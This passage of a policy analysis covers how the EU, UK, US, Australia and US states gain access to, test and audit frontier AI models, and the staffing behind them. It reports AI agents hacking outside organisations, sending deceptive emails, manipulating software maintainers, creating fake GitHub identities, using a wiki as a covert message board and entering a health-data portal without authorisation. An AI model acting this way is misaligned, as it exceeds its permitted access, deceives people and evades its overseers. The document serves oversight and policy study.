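The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.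 The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to the news agency Agence Europe, which Cornelißen cites.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to further details from that report, relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

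The Commission has confirmed part of this account. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for its technology policy, said the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She told the scientific panel on October 9 that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She described the requests in Dublin five days later without naming the companies.

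In the METR investigation, OpenAI could turn down Wijk and colleagues' request for much broader data. If Euronews is right, the AI Office found the companies' documents inadequate and, unlike METR, could then make a request backed by fines.

However, the Office's legal right to the answers may not be secure. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and according to Constantin, lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the Act. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack, so on this reading the EU's strongest powers might not cover it.

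The Commission could reply that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The Commission would have a stronger case with a model that European customers can already use, because it could ask how the company contains that model during further tests. A court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption reaches.

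Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". By early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used its powers only to request information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic on November 24.

### What EU officials and experts may reveal

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. According to Recital 167, the purpose of these rules is to ensure trustful and constructive cooperation. Deletion reduces the damage from a later break-in, but it may prevent anyone from rechecking the evidence years afterwards.

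Members of the scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality and are bound by the professional secrecy rule in the EU treaties, which continues to apply after their work ends. An academic on the panel who learned how a company trains its models could not use that information in a paper. Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, by contrast, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, though not those covering trade secrets.

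The duty does not stop authorities from issuing warnings or exchanging information with each other. It also does not apply where EU trade secret law allows disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

The panel must publish its members' names, their declarations of interest and the conclusions of its hearings. It must also publish its opinions and recommendations, unless doing so would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to justify withholding a lot.

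When the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each claim that something is secret. The company must supply a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company time to object.

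In EU proceedings, an authority with no commercial stake in the non-public information decides what to remove. This is a major difference from the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the company usually decides. But these rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings. None of the articles on evaluations, orders and fines requires the Commission to publish the results of a model evaluation, so the public may not learn of an evaluation that does not lead to a penalty.

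### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | The AI Act | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies |
| **What it can demand** | Documents, information and access to models | Nothing beyond what a company has agreed to | Nothing beyond what a company has agreed to |
| **If a company refuses** | Fines, and restrictions on the model | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
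| **What the public sees** | Panel opinions and warnings; no duty to publish evaluations | Some findings | Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause public reports |

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or an interview. If a company declines to take part, the institute can test the released product through an ordinary account, but it cannot test the model before release or with its safeguards removed.

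In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. Semafor did not report Anthropic's reasons. A concern about leaks would deserve some weight, and more than a wish to avoid delaying a release. That same week, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access". It therefore chose a private evaluator over a government institute for a time, and British law gave the institute no way to object.

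The EU also depends on agreement for some of its testing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on September 10 that access had come after about three months. Cornelißen adds that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA cannot order access under Article 92, so the testing presumably relied on the companies' consent. The delay suggests that one EU body's legal right to access a model does not automatically give access to another body that needs it.

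Testing by agreement can still produce uncomfortable public findings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes results the UK institute published from its own hacking tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

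The institute also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had begun to target real systems. It explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Although the institute had no power to compel the tests, the public learned something unflattering about two companies and the institute itself.

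CAISI has similar limits because it cannot force a company to sign a testing agreement. But a company may hesitate to offend a government that is also a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute did not involve CAISI's tests, but it showed other companies that refusing the government can have serious consequences even when no law requires them to agree.

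### The American turn to secrecy

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The sources said CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies while the administration carried out a new executive order.

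That order, number 14409, set up a voluntary process through which companies can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides whether the result makes the model a "covered frontier model". Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

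The White House presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to participating companies. The executive order is public, so outsiders know that the framework should include rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure, but they do not know what those rules require.

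Nolan describes parts of the framework, citing people familiar with the process. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

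Companies should reportedly submit a version of the model as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would stay in high-security environments, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. This could reduce the risk from internal use for a few weeks. But the company may already have used the model internally for months, and a prototype that it never plans to launch would probably not enter the process.

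The order provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to the most capable models, but Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. If none does, British and European officials may have to wait until a model is released, even if the company is willing to let them test it earlier.

### The case for secrecy and the objections

The Journal reported that the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers can learn which model to use from a report that one model is unusually good at finding a certain kind of software flaw. If the report also explains how the testers got past the safeguards, it helps attackers get past them too.

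There is also good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model on the answers, as people feared in the FrontierMath case. The tests may also contain real, unrepaired weaknesses in important software. With an exact threshold, a company might be able to make a model score just below it and avoid the review.

These reasons apply to test questions, detailed results and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker for the framework's basic rules. A hostile government would gain little from knowing which agencies review a model, what a company has to sign, or how an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner. Secrecy would also do little to stop companies from exploiting the definitions, because the administration has already shown the framework to the companies best able to do so.

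In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories included Public Citizen and Free Press on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They wrote that a lack of accountability would damage public trust, that Congress should be involved, and that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for the document.

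The groups' wider aims differ. ARI wants enforceable safety rules and argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours light regulation, fears that officials are creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Smaller companies share part of that fear, because customers may prefer models that appear to have government approval, and a company that hasn't seen the rules doesn't know how to get that approval.

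Thierer's objection has some force even though the framework is voluntary. A company that wants government contracts may feel unable to decline a review, and secret criteria make it hard to show that officials treated it unfairly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned". Using a civilian agency would not guarantee such openness, since CAISI is a civilian agency and officials told it to stop publishing.

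The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes keeping the tests classified but having government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

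This would probably find some technical mistakes without revealing the tests to attackers. But the research centres work for the Defense Department, so they could not fully replace scrutiny by people outside the government. The review would also take longer, which matters when the whole window is 30 days.

### What the public can learn from government access

A government with access to a model can protect people without publishing anything. It can warn power companies about a new kind of attack or persuade the developer to repair a safeguard before release. CAISI can presumably still do both. But without public reports, outsiders can't tell how often it finds serious problems, whether companies fix them, or whether officials overlook a danger for political reasons.

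On September 5, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The Commission can use the report's date to check whether OpenAI was late, but without it the public cannot tell whether the Commission is enforcing the rule. Publishing the date would not have helped an attacker or a competitor, though the Commission may have withheld it to protect a possible investigation.

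Governments could publish a short record of each evaluation without revealing dangerous details. It could include the model's name, what access the testers had, how long they worked, whether they found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it. If even a general finding would help attackers, the government could delay publishing it until the company had fixed the problem. The UK institute's account of the 19 unauthorised actions contained much more than this, but it described broad types of behaviour and did not give instructions for an attack.

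Even full access to a model does not reveal every decision behind a company's claim that the model is safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside AI companies but argues that access is only the first step. Companies choose what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not require companies to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

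For example, a company could state that it stopped a hacking test after three weeks because its budget ran out, although the model was still improving. Readers would then know that the final score was a lower bound, and the company would not have to publish any test questions. A company could still give a misleading reason, so the AI Office would sometimes need to compare the statement with internal records, which Article 91 already lets it request.

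## Laws that require companies to be audited by outsiders

The AI Office's right to request records has an effect only when officials use it, and a regulator that is short of staff or sees no cause for suspicion may never inspect a company. A legal duty to be audited applies on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Every year, for example, the company must hire a qualified outsider, open its records and give the regulator the report. The regulator then needs fewer technical staff and can use the reports to decide where to inspect. The drawback is that the company can usually replace the auditor the following year, which may make the auditor reluctant to report problems.

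A law of this kind has to settle six matters:

1. who qualifies as an auditor;
2. what the auditor may see;
3. the standard it applies;
4. who selects and pays it;
5. what the public can read;
6. what follows a bad result.

A gap in one part of an audit law can make the other parts ineffective. For example, an auditor with complete access will achieve little if the law only requires the auditor to check whether the company kept a promise, and the promise is so vague that nothing the company does could violate it.

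### Illinois and the other states

California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them yearly from 2026 and let the attorney general read the unredacted reports, according to a summary on the legislative database LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under SB 53 as it stands, the largest companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor.

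Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI companies when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The requirement applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable in California or New York law (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start only in January 2028, which gives companies time to prepare, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

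Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The checking is independent, but each company still writes much of the standard. It must publish a safety framework that covers listed topics, such as the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous, but the law does not set those thresholds. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, so a company with lax thresholds can pass by following them.

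The text that the state Senate passed gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It does not mention interviews, so an auditor who agrees with Chiodo that people matter more than documents would have to argue that access to staff is implied. The company can restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

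The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and must describe and justify its redactions. The attorney general can request the report, but the company may provide a redacted version. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had access to the unredacted report.

Virginia and California do not require anyone to audit an AI company, though the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups them with Illinois. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

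California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring companies to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, the bill prepares for audits that a future law might require. An evaluator that checked compliance with SB 53 would probably need to register, but one that only tested whether a model deceives its users probably would not.

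### The EU Code's external evaluators

The AI Act does not require a company to involve outsiders when it evaluates its own model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, however, must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing test as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the absence to the AI Office. The field is so small that a company could realistically find nobody qualified, but it could also deter good evaluators by offering unattractive terms.

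In July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring how qualified evaluators are. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission published its account of the workshop in October and described the views in it as open to change. A score would let officials give less weight to evaluations by evaluators who lack expertise or independence, without forbidding companies to use them.

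### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's record shows that the bill went to two committees the same day and lists no later action. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

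The bill contains two checks. The first is a yearly audit of whether a company has followed its own published framework, described in language close to the Illinois act's. The bill expressly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

The second applies only to the very largest developers. They must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and practices are good enough. Among the measures with published details, only this one has an outsider judge a company's promises as well as its performance. It also covers models used only inside the company, so it could apply to a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The government could order an extra assessment after an incident.

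Under the standard for this second check, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a company expects its model to speed up drug discovery, and the verifier thinks there is a small chance that the model will help someone cause a billion dollars of damage. The verifier would have to estimate both the benefit and the risk. There is no accepted method for doing this, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

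The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any defects, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturns a favourable finding, the verifier must report that within a week.

The bill also has an official settle disputes over redactions, which most known agreements with evaluators do not. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction as too broad. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can then read the redacted text in private and must decide within 30 days whether the law allows the redaction. The verifier and the public have no right to start such a review.

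| | **EU Code of Practice** | **Illinois act** | **FRONTIER Act: yearly audit** | **FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| **Companies covered** | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
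| **Who qualifies** | Evaluators with relevant expertise and good security | Auditors with proven competence, including experience of working with AI safety specialists | Same as Illinois | Organisations with a federal licence |
| **Access** | Adequate access, information and time | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Same, without redactions |
| **Standard** | Systemic risks that the company must assess | The law and the company's own framework | The company's own framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
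| **Selection and payment** | Company selects; evaluator must be independent | Company selects and pays; fee may not depend on the result | Same as Illinois | Company selects from licensed organisations |
| **Public information** | Summary of the company's own report, where needed to reduce risk | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; officials can challenge cuts |
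| **After a bad result** | Company must reconsider the risk; AI Office can investigate | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for violations | Up to $1 million a day for violations | Referral to the government; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could reject its verifier's recommendations, say so honestly and carry on, provided that the danger was not imminent. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The bill also penalises companies that deny access, miss a deadline or mislead the government, but it does not list rejecting the verifier's recommendations among those violations. Publicity might still make rejecting them uncomfortable, and a company that broke its own framework could be fined.

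The Illinois act and the bill's yearly audit requirement both forbid the company and the auditor to have a "financial interest" in each other. Neither defines the phrase, which would clearly cover shares but perhaps not a large commercial relationship like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. The rule would not cover a rival's stake in the auditor, since the rival is not the company under audit.

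### Australia, the ASSURE Act and the Paris Call

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health system. The government commissioned a review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and on November 10 announced mandatory standards and a regulator to enforce them, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. The most advanced AI companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. One recommendation is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

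The announcement left most of the six matters open, including who would choose the evaluator and what the evaluator could publish. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has not set a date for introducing the legislation.

California's newest proposal, AB 1, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development of the most advanced models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, called the ASSURE Act, on December 7. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), also describes emergency orders that could contain an incident or force a company to disclose information about it. Companies would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally and again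 before releasing it.

If the state assigned evaluators, companies could no longer choose friendly ones, as they still can under the voluntary pledges of September and the Illinois act. The summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could publish or which employees they could question. The bill still has to pass both chambers, and the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027 would decide whether to sign it.

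International commitments are much looser. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Paris Call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits or deadlines. A company could therefore decline a test it considered inappropriate without breaking its commitment.

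### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of a much simpler kind of AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool approves 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one.

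For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so one that says a person makes the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds neither document on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, uses no such tool or is ignoring the law.

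Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's law on hiring tools. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also tested the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools, so a candidate who suspected a problem might not have reached the right office.

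The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks New York City's law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois act avoids part of this problem because it bases its audit requirement on revenue and the computing power spent on training, so a company can't escape it by adding a human reviewer. Illinois officials also have only a few companies to watch, while New York City has many thousands of employers. But the Illinois attorney general could repeat the city's mistake of waiting for complaints, and few outsiders would know enough about an AI company's internal practices to complain.

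### Controlling the auditors

Financial auditing has also had the problem that clients choose and pay their own examiners. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a levy.

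A similar board for AI would give an auditor a reason to be strict even if that displeased its client. Without such a board, a lenient auditor keeps the contract and may never face consequences. A board inspector might reopen the file, find that the auditor ignored a failed test, and end its business with every client. If the board left companies free to choose their auditors, as PCAOB rules do, auditors would still have a commercial reason to be no stricter than the board required.

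Accreditation works earlier, by keeping out firms that lack the necessary skill or independence. It also gives accredited firms a licence they can lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the government must revoke its verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the defect and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record what they find. They may also report trivial defects to protect themselves, and a long list of those can hide a serious one.

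The bill also weakens a second source of pressure on verifiers, the threat of lawsuits. A licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and only if the victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since a small organisation could never pay for a disaster that cost billions. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation without having to pay damages.

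In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the company, choose the auditor. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors could then no longer win more work by pleasing the companies they examine. They would depend on the clearinghouse for work instead, which would be an improvement as long as it rewarded accuracy and resisted political pressure. The fees would also support new auditing firms, which might otherwise struggle to find a first client.

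Experimental evidence from another industry supports this arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required many of them to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

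The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieves on its own. Checking a smoke reading is also much easier than checking a claim that a model would not deceive its developers. If a second auditor cannot reliably repeat the first one's measurement, a clearinghouse has no good way to reward accuracy.

The small number of organisations able to do the work would also limit the clearinghouse. A random draw might often select the evaluator the company would have picked, or one that already works for its main rival. And because the scheme is optional, the companies with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could address this by making participation part of a duty to be audited.

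### Objections and replies

Many critics think the science of AI assessment is not ready. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain hard to build, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing and a state regime could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

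Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that Congress should license verifiers and let them choose their methods. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute so that practice can change with the technology. Fathom, the group that Andrew Freedman heads, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods as long as the government holds them all to one public standard.

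This reply addresses the worry that a law would freeze bad tests in place, but somebody must still be able to recognise a good test. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, which requires the knowledge that critics say is missing. Competition could also make audits less rigorous, since a company choosing between licensed verifiers might prefer the one that asks fewer questions. The threat of losing a licence counters this only if someone notices that the verifier was wrong, and catastrophes are rare enough that a poor method might stay in use for years.

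Auditing whether a company kept its promises depends less on unsettled science than auditing the risk from its models. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the right person approved the release and whether monitoring was switched on. Starting with such audits, as Illinois does, seems sensible while methods for judging risk improve, though the results would provide little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

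The second common objection is cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft of the federal bill drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime". The sponsors answer that the final version covers only a handful of companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin contrasts those companies with start-ups, which the bill would not cover.

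The sponsors seem mostly right about cost. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit that gives moderate assurance to cost roughly $1 million, which would be 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered in Illinois. For a company at the ASSURE Act's threshold, it would equal 1% of research spending, not counting the staff time needed to answer an embedded team. Companies could afford that, though it would be harder for one with large research costs and little income. Smaller firms could still face indirect costs if their customers began to expect an audit that the law did not require.

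Audits may also create false comfort. An auditor in Illinois could truthfully report full compliance by a company whose framework permits a dangerous release, and readers could take "independently audited" to mean "safe". The usual response is to require auditors to state the limits of their work in their reports. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to describe any material restriction on their access, and the Illinois act requires auditors to disclose their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

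Most people will read only the audit summary, which the company publishes under both the Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act. Illinois forbids materially misleading statements about how well a company has followed its framework, which would cover a summary that presented a qualified finding as a clean one. The FRONTIER Act's ban on misleading the public applies to the reports that companies publish when they release a model, and does not expressly extend to audit summaries. Its sponsors could close that gap by requiring the auditor to write the summary.

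## What public bodies need: staff, money and computing power

Requiring AI companies to be audited leaves officials with less to do, but someone in government still has to notice when an auditor's report lacks substance. The EU's AI Office also has to examine a model itself when the company's documents are not enough. Like any public body, it needs technical staff, money, computing power and institutional knowledge to do this. Institutional knowledge means knowing a particular company, such as what it calls its models, which team keeps which logs, and what it promised a year ago.

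Staff, money and computing power can only partly replace one another. A public body with enough money can buy computing power within days, but hiring skilled staff is slow, and almost impossible if pay rules keep salaries far below what companies offer. Good engineers can design a cheaper test, but they can't learn what a model does with a large computing budget unless someone pays for one. Institutional knowledge takes longest to build, because officials acquire it mostly by dealing with the same company for years, and the public body loses it when they leave.

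### How a legal power lapses

The European Commission may demand a model's weights, but officials would need a cluster of specialised chips to run it. Without engineers, they might run it badly and conclude that it was harmless. If they had no money for a long court case, they might accept a weak promise from the company. An official who knew only OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would have had no reason to ask about the prototype that was about to attack Hugging Face.

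In each case the public body keeps its legal power, but the company learns that it will face no consequences for a late or incomplete answer. Much the same happened with New York City's law on hiring tools, where the department responsible mostly waited for complaints.

The AI Office has avoided that so far, but its staff are stretched. In August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies. Its two enforcement units had 71 people between them that month, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is little more than two people per company, and they also had to enforce the rest of the AI Act.

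### Three public bodies and their budgets

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office as a whole had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At that time it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

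The European Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for the two enforcement units during 2027 if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). But the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has also made the office responsible for many products that companies build on their own models. The law is now in force, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In its financial statement for the proposed law, available from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 38 of them new. The 40 or so hires may therefore cover little more than the new work. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, Lawfare reports.

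The office runs evaluations and builds tests itself. It can also appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific panel, and it gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has the strongest technical team of the three. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models in-house and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. DSIT (2025), its parent department at the time, planned to reduce the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year until 2030, a 9% cut before inflation. DSIT described this funding as enough to maintain current operations. In July 2026 a new government disbanded DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI",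 Computer Weekly reported.

The American body, CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal year 2027, up from a base of $11 million. In mid-November the Senate's version of the spending bill was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

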